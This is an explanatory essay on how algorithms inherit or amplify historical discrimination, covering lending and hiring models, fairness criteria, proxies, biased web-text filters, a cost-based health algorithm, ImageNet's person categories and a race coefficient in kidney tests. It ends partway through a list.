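# Whether Algorithms Amplify Historical Discrimination, and What Fixing It Before the Output Would Require

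## What the question means and the terms it needs

Algorithmic discrimination is the unequal treatment of groups by automated systems that score, rank, describe or decide. Most of these systems learn from records made in societies where lenders, employers, schools and police forces treated some groups worse than others. Historical discrimination means past treatment of this kind whose effects persist in records, institutions or people's circumstances. Researchers disagree about whether a system passes this discrimination on unchanged, amplifies it or reduces it. They also disagree about the remedy. Developers can correct the system's output, or they can correct the data, the labels, the categories or the way the model encodes people internally before it produces that output.

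Mortgage lending in the United States is one example of what the records contain. In 2023 lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for ordinary home purchase loans and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). A gap remains after adjustment for credit score, income, debt and loan size. Some of the inequality arises before a lender makes a decision. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) examined 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41 percent more likely than White borrowers to have incomplete ones.

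### A lender's model, from old records to new ones

Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed in 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. This account comes from the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, and Earnest denies the allegations in it.

Until 2018, underwriters at the lender Earnest could override the company's model on both approval and price. They used a five-page list of factors with no written rule for weighing them, and could give better terms to some applicants, such as those with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

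A developer who wants to learn from such files has to choose a target variable, which is the quantity the model predicts and often a stand-in for what the user really cares about. Earnest's first model, for refinancing student loans, was designed to predict default, using variables and weights that people had picked by hand. The state alleges that Earnest then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Developers can test a model of default against actual defaults, but a model of past decisions counts as accurate when it repeats them.

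Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic for which the law restricts unequal treatment. Until September 2017, the refinancing model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college as an input. That rate does not include the applicant's race, but the state alleges that its use penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute without directly recording it.

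In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded targets as closely as possible. An association caused by past discrimination can improve the fit as much as one that reflects ability to pay.

Earnest's early scorecard combined subscores. A neural network, such as the language models behind chatbots, first turns each application into vectors of numbers called activations, which are its internal representation of the applicant. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, looked inside one such model and found that a college's name was enough to activate its internal signal for race. They compared Howard, a historically Black university, with Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black.

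The model produces a score or an answer, and someone still has to turn it into a decision. At Earnest, automatic rejection rules and human overrides both played a part. The decision then shapes the next set of records, because only people who receive a loan can build a repayment history on it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) explains that once a lender adopts an approval rule, its future data cover only people who met that rule, so the data added to its training set are biased. An applicant whom the model wrongly rejects cannot show the error by repaying the loan.

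### Amplification against three baselines

A system amplifies discrimination if the disparity in its output is larger than a baseline disparity. People who use the word often don't state the baseline, which can be the disparity in the training data, in the real world or in the human decisions that the system replaces. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes the biases of language models as exaggerated relative to both the training data and the humans who produced it. These two claims need separate measurements.

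Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The figures are invented.

| Out of 100 in each group | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan (real world) | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Marked as repaid in the old files (training data) | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Approved by loan officers (human decisions) | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Approved by the model | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The old files understate group B's repayments because staff logged its late payments more strictly. A model with a gap of about 15 points would have reproduced the disparity in this training data. The actual model amplifies it, with a gap of 20 points, compared with 10 in the real world and 30 for the loan officers. A bank that says its model reduces discrimination and a critic who says it amplifies discrimination could therefore both be telling the truth.

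Published results differ in the same way. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of the automated scoring of English language learners, uses the training data as its baseline. It defines amplification as the model's disparity minus the disparity in that data, one of several metrics in use. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies the same baseline to data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the dataset, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be in the high-risk class. A simple statistical model trained on that data put them there 2.66 times as often. The paper reports an amplification of 20.58 percent, which measures how much further the white rate divided by the Black rate moved from 1. The multiple grew by 28 percent, from 2.07 to 2.66, so the size of the effect depends on how one expresses it even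 when the baseline is fixed.

Cook and Kazinnik used human decisions as their baseline. They gave five open language models 197 simulated mortgage applications, each in two versions that differed only in the applicant's stated race, and asked what interest rate to charge. With full financial details, the models' rates were on average 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher for Black applicants. An earlier study of human lending had found a gap of 13.1 basis points, or 6.5 after controlling for applicants' finances. Four of the five models exceeded 6.5. But when one model was given only a credit score and a race, the gap reversed, with rates 97 basis points lower for Black applicants. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because the models date from mid-2024 and the prompts named race outright. When Cook and Kazinnik replaced race with the name of a college,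 the gap remained above 6.5 basis points in three of the five models.

A model's results can be compared with equality, but their distance from equality does not measure amplification. If a hiring model recommends 40 women for every 60 men, its recommendations are unequal. Whether it has amplified anything depends on how many women applied, how many were marked as suitable in the old files, or how many the recruiters used to pick.

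### Three criteria for a fair decision

A gap in approvals is only one way to measure unfairness. Suppose the model scores each of the same 200 applicants either 0.9 or 0.4, which is their estimated probability of repayment. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 70 |
| Approved (score 0.9) | 80, of whom 72 repay | 60, of whom 54 repay |
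| Refused (score 0.4) | 20, of whom 8 would have repaid | 40, of whom 16 would have repaid |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| Good applicants refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |
| Bad applicants approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Repayment among those scored 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment among those scored 0.4 | 40% | 40% |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups, regardless of how many people in each would repay. The model fails this test because it approves 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other.

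A model has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. The model here fails this test too. Among people who would have repaid, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be turned away as those in group A. Among people who would default, those in group A are twice as likely to get a loan as those in group B.

Calibration requires a given score to indicate the same likelihood of repayment in either group. In both groups, nine in ten people who score 0.9 repay, and four in ten of those who score 0.4 would, so the model is calibrated.

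The lender can therefore point to calibration and the rejected applicants to the error rates, and both have their facts right. The conflict comes from the difference in base rates, the share of each group for whom the predicted outcome is true, here 80 and 70 percent. When base rates differ, a calibrated but imperfect score must produce unequal error rates.

The table also contains numbers that no real lender has. Nobody observes whether the 60 refused applicants would have repaid, so a lender cannot calculate from its own files what share of good applicants it refused. The repayments it does observe may carry the old distortion. If staff keep logging group B strictly and mark five of its 54 punctual borrowers as late, the files will show 49 repayments among 60 loans, or 82 percent. A score of 0.9 then looks too generous to group B, and a lender who recalibrated on those files would tighten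 the group's terms because of its own staff's errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the general point that when labels are biased, only criteria that ignore the target can control the bias. In the experiments it reports, those criteria were demographic parity and withholding the protected attribute from the model.

### Two senses of "representation"

Representation can mean depiction, that is, which groups appear in a picture, a search result or a set of categories, and how they are portrayed. It can also mean encoding, the vectors a model uses to store an input before it produces an output. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case that involves both. Image-tagging systems often labelled pictures of female snowboarders as showing men. The wrong tag is a matter of depiction, which Katzman, Wang and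 colleagues attribute to an encoding in which "snowboarder" and "man" had become inseparable.

A system may depict groups evenly even when its vectors separate them sharply. A vector that carries information about sex does not depict anyone, and its presence alone does not show that the system uses that information in a decision.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use "representation bias" to mean that a dataset contains too few examples of some people or places. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, of which about 45 percent came from the United States and 1 percent from China. "Under-sampling" is a plainer term for this, and is harder to confuse with other uses of "bias".

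### Allocative and representational harm

Allocative harm is the unfair denial of a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job. Representational harm is the demeaning, stereotyped or missing depiction of a group, whether or not any decision follows. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced machine-learning researchers to this distinction in 2017. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, credit them with the field's first discussion of allocative harm. Crawford brought the distinction to a wider audience in a conference keynote that December. According to Gizmodo's report, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, she said that a system does representational harm when it helps to keep certain groups in a subordinate position because of who they are. One of her examples was Google Photos,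 which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

Allocative harm is easier to count than representational harm because each refusal happens to a particular person at a particular time. Representational harm slowly affects what people believe about a group, and Katzman and colleagues hold that it harms the standing of the whole group rather than particular individuals. It can also lead to allocative harm. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant may see such an advertisement and hire someone else.

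A loan refusal can do more than allocative harm because it comes with reasons that describe the applicant. Agarwal and colleagues showed four small open language models 8,373 real mortgage applications, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income. The prompts gave the minority share of each neighbourhood's population but no information about credit history. Yet when a finance-tuned model refused both versions of applications from mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, it cited credit history in 52.6 percent of the original versions and 45.9 percent of the mostly White ones. Agarwal and colleagues caution that applications with so little information may have pushed the models to rely on the neighbourhood. Even so, a refusal that cited credit history both denied the applicant a loan and described them as a bad credit risk without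 evidence.

### Where corrections enter the pipeline

An output-level intervention changes what a system says or decides without aiming to change what it has learned about groups. In the worked example, the lender could reach demographic parity by approving 20 more people from group B, without changing the model or its scores. On average, eight of the 20 would repay and 12 would default. For generative systems, the intervention is usually an instruction or a filter. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", and that the company responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

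In an upstream intervention, a developer might collect different records, relabel them, choose another target, redraw the categories or change the training procedure. A representation-level intervention comes later, but still before the output, and changes the model's activations. Cook and Kazinnik derived a vector for race from pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", and used it to shift the model's activations as it processed an application. This cut the gaps in interest rates by a third on average. They tuned the strength of the shift on the same applications they used to measure this reduction, so the figure is a best case.

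Post-training, the later stage that teaches a language model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted answers, is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights, as upstream work does, but is usually meant to improve the model's answers. Biderman and colleagues group it with input and output filters as an attempt to "fix it in post".

An early correction can still be the wrong one. If the records accurately describe an unjust world, there is no error for better data collection to remove. A developer can give some records more weight than others, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the new weights embed a judgement about how the world should have been. Suresh and Guttag give two hypothetical cases in which the same repair works in one and fails in the other. A medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women, and it improves when she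 adds more records of women who had them. Her colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, so he adds many more women's résumés. This changes nothing, because his labels were ratings by human assessors and the new résumés came with the same kind of ratings.

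## How past inequity enters training data

The ratings used to train the failed hiring model were labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict. Past inequity can affect labels, and it can also affect whose outcomes an institution records, how strictly it measures them, how much it knows about each person, and who appears in the data.

### Past decisions as labels

An employer that trains a model on its old hiring decisions gives it past applications and the recruiter's decision on each. The model learns which features of an application were associated with approval. If recruiters marked women down, features that are more common in women's CVs will lower an applicant's score.

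Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment became a standard example of how past inequity enters training data. In 2014 a team there began building software that gave CVs one to five stars, according to sources who spoke to Reuters. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges, writes Goodman in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the results were also almost random, and that Amazon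 shut the project down.

A shortage of women among past applicants does not have to lower women's scores. A model that compares successful with unsuccessful applicants could learn, even from a few women, that women did as well as men. But a model that rewards resemblance to past CVs, which is the danger Goodman describes, will give lower scores to CVs with features that were rare in the past ones.

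### Outcomes known only for the people selected

A lender can avoid copying old decisions by training on repayment records instead, but it has no such records for the applicants it refused. Similarly, courts can learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they release them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose 70 percent of applicants with short credit histories would repay in both group A and group B. Loan officers accept 50 of these applicants from group A with little scrutiny, and 35 repay. From group B they accept only the ten with the most savings, and nine repay. If the files leave out savings, applicants with short histories appear more likely to repay in group B (90 percent) than in group A (70 percent). If the officers had refused everyone in group B, the model would have had to extrapolate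 from group A.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found two ways around this gap in US mortgage data. They checked whether unsuccessful mortgage applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. They also used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole communities. Banks lend more just before an examination, so the researchers could use the extra borrowers to see how people near the cut-off repay.

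### Uneven measurement

Police records contain arrests, which depend on policing as well as on offending. Suppose two districts have equal populations, and the residents of each commit a total of 100 offences a year. Police patrol the first district more heavily and make 40 arrests there, compared with 20 in the second. A model trained to predict arrests would rate residents of the first district as twice as risky. Testing it on the next year's arrests would seem to confirm this, because those arrests also reflect the uneven patrols. If the prediction led police to patrol the first district even more, they would make more arrests there.

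Records can also miss more in one group than in another. Medical datasets often use diagnosis as a proxy for disease, but Suresh and Guttag note that diagnoses are missed more often in some groups, with racial and gender disparities for conditions that involve pain. A model trained on such data underestimates how sick these patients are. Medical spending, which one widely used algorithm used to measure need, has a similar flaw.

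### Thin credit files

An accurate record can still contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson studied a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, using data on 50 million consumers. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC was 7 percent lower for ethnic and racial minorities than for others, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

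A noisy score hurts strong applicants even if it is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, a lender who knows how noisy the score is combines it with the average for the applicant's group. With a single score, the estimate is:

estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *h* / (*h* + *h*₀)

Here *h* is the precision of the score, which falls as noise rises, and *h*₀ is larger when members of the group are more alike. Suppose an applicant scores 80, the group average is 60 and the lender requires an estimate of 70. If the file is detailed and *w* is 0.8, the estimate is 76 and the lender approves the loan. If the file is thin and *w* is 0.4, the estimate drops to 68 and the lender refuses. When the group average is above the cut-off, noise can instead help weak applicants.

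Blattner and Nelson tried two obvious technical fixes for the gap in accuracy between the groups. They trained a separate model for each group, using up to 219 variables from credit reports, and they reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither change meaningfully narrowed the gap, probably because the same variables predicted default in much the same way in both groups, so training separate models added little.

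The scores were less accurate for people whose credit files held less information. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the files, including the number of accounts, past defaults and the mix of loans, explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy between minority and other consumers. Adding more people to the data, which helped the heart-attack model, would not have fixed this, because each person's file needed more information. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, making scores equally precise for both groups reduced the disparity in approval rates by up to half.

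### People missing from the sample

Training data can leave some people out entirely, whereas someone with a thin credit file at least appears in it. Boston's Street Bump app used residents' phones to detect potholes, so it collected less data from neighbourhoods with poorer or older residents, where fewer people had smartphones. Even a proportional sample may contain too few members of a small group. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which 5 percent are pregnant. A model has less data from which to learn about pregnancy, even if that share matches the population.

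Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that the performance of three commercial facial analysis products varied with gender and skin tone, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Suresh and Guttag cite its finding that the products performed significantly worse on dark-skinned women. An audit like this compares a product's answers with the correct ones for each group, so outsiders can do it without seeing the training data. The audit alone therefore cannot establish whether a shortage of dark-skinned faces in that data caused the errors.

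The study helped establish audits as a way to hold AI companies accountable. Some later researchers have shifted their focus from the accuracy of facial recognition to whether anyone should use it at all, because even an accurate system can subject poor people to heavier surveillance.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Developers sometimes delete race or sex from the data and call the model blind to it. This fails when proxies for the deleted variable remain, and a proxy can be a combination of variables that each look harmless alone.

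| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the east, owns a home | 45 | 5 |
| Lives in the east, rents | 5 | 45 |
| Lives in the west, owns a home | 5 | 45 |
| Lives in the west, rents | 45 | 5 |

Half of the people in each district belong to group A, as do half of the owners and half of the renters, so neither district nor owning versus renting is enough on its own to help predict a person's group. Using both predicts it correctly for 180 of the 200 people.

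Now suppose that loan officers approved 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, whatever their district or housing. A flexible model trained on those decisions without data on group membership gives eastern owners and western renters a 77 percent chance of approval, and everyone else 53 percent. The average is about 75 percent for group A and 55 percent for group B. Leaving out group membership cuts the gap from 30 points to 19, but it also lowers the scores of the ten members of group A whose circumstances are typical of group B.

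Proxies in real data often reflect past discrimination. For decades US lenders withheld loans from Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and because neighbourhoods are still segregated, an address helps predict race. Blattner and Nelson inferred consumers' race and ethnicity from names and addresses. But they also cite earlier research that found the variables in typical credit-scoring models do not act as proxies for race, so developers have to test each dataset for proxies.

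In *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias*, Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues (2025) argue that algorithms produce proxy discrimination even unintentionally, without any protected variable in the model. They object to the definition used by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a body of US state lawmakers, which requires intent.

Ordinary text may have no demographic column to delete, and the wording itself can reveal a writer's background. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine language models the same problems in Standard American English and in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dialect from a model's internal representation with at least 99 percent accuracy. This does not prove that the models used the information, but in a related test, models from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,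 reasoned less well in African American English.

Yang also compared how different texts would change a model's weights during training. Two versions of the same problem, one in standard English and one in African American English, produced less similar changes than two unrelated texts in standard English. This suggests that training on more standard English cannot fully make up for a lack of African American English.

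### Web text and its filters

Language models learn mostly from text that developers scrape from the web and then filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, one such collection of about 365 million documents. In a sample of its pages, 51.3 percent came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that scraping and quality filtering tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

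C4's creators removed every page that contained a word on a blocklist. Only 31 percent of the removed pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled belonged to largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of removed pages, they judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

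The blocklist also removed 42 percent of the pages that software classified as African American English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the software was trained on tweets and often misclassified text in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check its classifications. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 percent of the texts that the software rated at least 90 percent likely to be in it. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names.

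Newer filters often use a classifier instead of a word list, for example to keep pages that resemble Wikipedia and discard the rest. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English, though the study relied on the same software to sort the texts. The remaining text can also represent the dialect poorly. The native speakers thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating it on social media. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of real conversation over tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

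Which group loses more text depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that a list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. But a quality filter modelled on pages that Reddit users recommended removed 33.1 percent of the women's mentions and 44.6 percent of the men's.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people, while a list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences about cisgender people. In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 88.5 percent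 of the text the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate.

A filter built on the dominant group's text does not always put others at a disadvantage. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones performed as well in other languages as classifiers made for those languages, without adding an English-centred bias. Scores did shift for languages outside the training data, so applying one cut-off to every language could still discard too much text in some. Outsiders can rarely check commercial models for such effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers had not released the code needed to reproduce their filters.

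## How the choice of target and categories carries inequity forward

Accurate and complete data can still lead to discrimination, because developers also choose what a model predicts and which categories it sorts people into.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the systems buy algorithms that rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at an academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3 percent of scores for its programme.

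The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but cost was a poor measure of illness. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on White patients with the same needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was about $1,800 a year. Suppose a health system spends $2,500 a year per condition on White patients and $2,000 on Black patients, and its programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A White patient with four conditions qualifies, but a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $8,000 and would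 need a fifth to qualify, even though both cost predictions are correct.

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 percent without the disparity. Their simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

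Retraining had a smaller effect. The researchers built new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's developer also found the original disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A score that combined predicted cost with predicted health reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84 percent.

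*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre, although the developer's national data make it unlikely that the finding is specific to that centre. The new target, a count of chronic conditions, is also flawed because it leaves out any that doctors missed.

Reweighting the records would not have solved the problem, because the costs were accurate for both groups. Developers can instead compare possible targets before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a measure called AEquity that does this. It identified the least biased of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available.

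### ImageNet's "person" categories

An image classifier can only output labels from its predefined set. ImageNet's creators took their labels from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers began in 1985. They kept the nouns, searched the web for pictures of each one and paid crowdworkers to check the results. The full dataset had 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 described people.

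The crowdworkers who labeled ImageNet saw a category, its definition and a set of photographs, and clicked on the photographs that matched. They could reject a picture, but nobody asked them whether the category made sense. The search engines that supplied the photographs also introduced stereotypes. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), an analysis by a team that included ImageNet's creators, gives the example of Bahamians. A photograph usually cannot show that someone is Bahamian, so a search for Bahamians returns people in traditional costume, and a worker can reasonably accept those pictures.

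*Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, objected to ImageNet's person categories. Some were slurs or insults, and a child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser". Others, such as "debtor" and "snob", described traits that a photograph cannot show. The essay compared this to physiognomy, the discredited belief that a face reveals character. It also objected to the hierarchy, which placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual" and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Paglen, an artist, led ImageNet Roulette, which let people upload photographs of themselves and see which of these labels a model would give them.

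The project brought wide attention to the categories, but the ImageNet team had already begun working on them. The team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted its analysis for review that August. Yang and colleagues filtered the categories in two steps.

| | Categories removed | Categories left |
|---|---|---|
| Original "person" categories | | 2,832 |
| Marked as offensive or sensitive by 12 graduate students | 1,593 | 1,239 |
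| Rated too hard to picture by crowdworkers | 1,081 | 158 |

"Sensitive" covered words that are harmless in themselves but could offend when applied to a stranger, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". In the second step, crowdworkers rated how easily each word called up a mental image, from 1 to 5, and only categories that averaged at least 4 were kept. These ratings are an imperfect test of whether a photograph can show the category. "Daughter" scored 5.0, although nothing in a picture of a woman or girl shows that she is a daughter, perhaps because the raters had daughters of their own.

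Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier on 143 of the categories that had passed the first step. It was right 63.8 percent of the time on the easily pictured ones and 53.0 percent on the rest. But it reached 89 percent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the pictures in that category showed ancient artefacts, and some contained no people. High accuracy therefore does not show that a category describes anything real about the people in it.

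ImageNet removed the rejected categories from its official download in 2021. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that, in the categories that remained, every picture under "rapper" showed a Black man and "legal representative" contained only men in business suits. The dataset also still included 25,593 images from deleted categories under other labels. They also found that, of 65 models in a popular online library, only one had been trained on the 2021 version, although 20 dated from after its release.

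How much harm the categories did in deployed systems is unknown. Most research on ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Luccioni and Crawford could not tell how many commercial systems had used the full dataset. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) argues that Crawford and Paglen made a classification error of their own by treating datasets with very different purposes and consent terms as one category, the "training set".

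### Race and gender labels on faces

Offensive category labels are easier to spot than a list of ordinary labels that is too short. UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, records gender as 0 for male or 1 for female and race as White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Anyone who uses these labels to audit a product will get one error rate for everybody in "Others". If the product fails often for one group in that category and rarely for the rest, the combined rate will hide the failure.

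After the Gender Shades audit, IBM tried to make facial recognition fairer by assembling about a million photographs in a dataset called Diversity in Faces. Three crowdworkers guessed the age and gender of the person in each picture. Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, writes that IBM then removed anyone who seemed to be neither male nor female. The dataset was meant to include more people, but it left some out because its gender categories didn't cover them. Crawford also cites a study by Os Keyes in which almost 95 percent of papers on automatic gender detection treated gender as binary.

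Annotators can disagree about such labels, but the finished dataset may not show it. Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers label people in ImageNet as "male", "female" or "unsure", and described the result as perceived gender. A label needed support from at least two workers and at least half of those who had seen the image. If three of five workers chose "male" and two chose "unsure", the image got the label "male", as if all five had agreed. Yang and colleagues also dropped workers whose answers on a set of test images differed too much from the researchers' own. This removes careless work but can also remove honest disagreement.

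They did not ask the workers to judge race. They considered colour, gender and age the only characteristics protected by US law that are visible in a photograph, and used skin colour as a substitute for race. They decided that publishing the labels would be unethical, and planned a tool that would let users balance the images without seeing the labels.

### A race coefficient in kidney tests

Race can also enter a formula directly. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood, so doctors use its level to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter. A standard equation from 2009 worked like this:

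estimated kidney function = (value from creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The equation's developers added the multiplier because Black participants in their data had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The difference was real, but the equation applied it to every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass or ancestry. An academic organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* objects to such clinical formulas in general, on the grounds that race is a "dynamic, sociopolitical category" that serves as a proxy for something the formula leaves unspecified.

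The multiplier affected access to kidney transplants. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis start accruing waiting time for a kidney from a deceased donor when their estimate falls to 20. Suppose two patients have the same creatinine, age and sex, which give an estimate of 18 before the multiplier. The White patient qualifies immediately, but the Black patient's estimate becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so that patient has to get sicker to qualify.

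In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function, fitted without race. It redistributed the error but did not eliminate it. The old equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Black patients now qualify for a transplant sooner, but an estimate that is too low can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug.

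The new equation did not restore the waiting time that people had already lost under the old one. From January 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to apply for their waiting time to be backdated. Hospitals had to find these candidates using the same racial category that had caused the delay. By March 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had gained time, about two years on average.

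### Whether better categories can solve the problem

Crawford argues that classifying people is an exercise of power. A system's designers decide which differences matter and who belongs in which group, usually without asking the people being classified. Once the categories are in use, they come to look like facts about the world, and people may change their behaviour to fit them.

Crawford's historical example is Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American physician who filled skulls with lead shot to measure their volume and ranked the races by the results. His measurements contained errors, but Crawford thinks correcting them would have missed the point, because ranking races was wrong from the start. She sees the same mistake when a company responds to a biased product by equalising its error rates and leaving its categories unchanged. She also points out that harmful categories have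 rarely disappeared through better science alone. The American Psychiatric Association, for example, stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973 after years of activism.

But people also need categories to expose discrimination. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the disparity in the health-cost algorithm only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Yang and colleagues note that most methods for making algorithms fairer also require labels for protected attributes. Crawford's argument is strongest against labeling people's identity or character based on their faces. It is weaker against a racial category that patients choose for themselves and researchers use to check how a hospital treats them.

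Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, objects that Crawford leaves it unclear whether the problem can be solved at all. He finds five arguments in her chapter. Three of them allow for a remedy:

- Developers could fix the categories with enough care and money.
- The categories will become fair only once society does.
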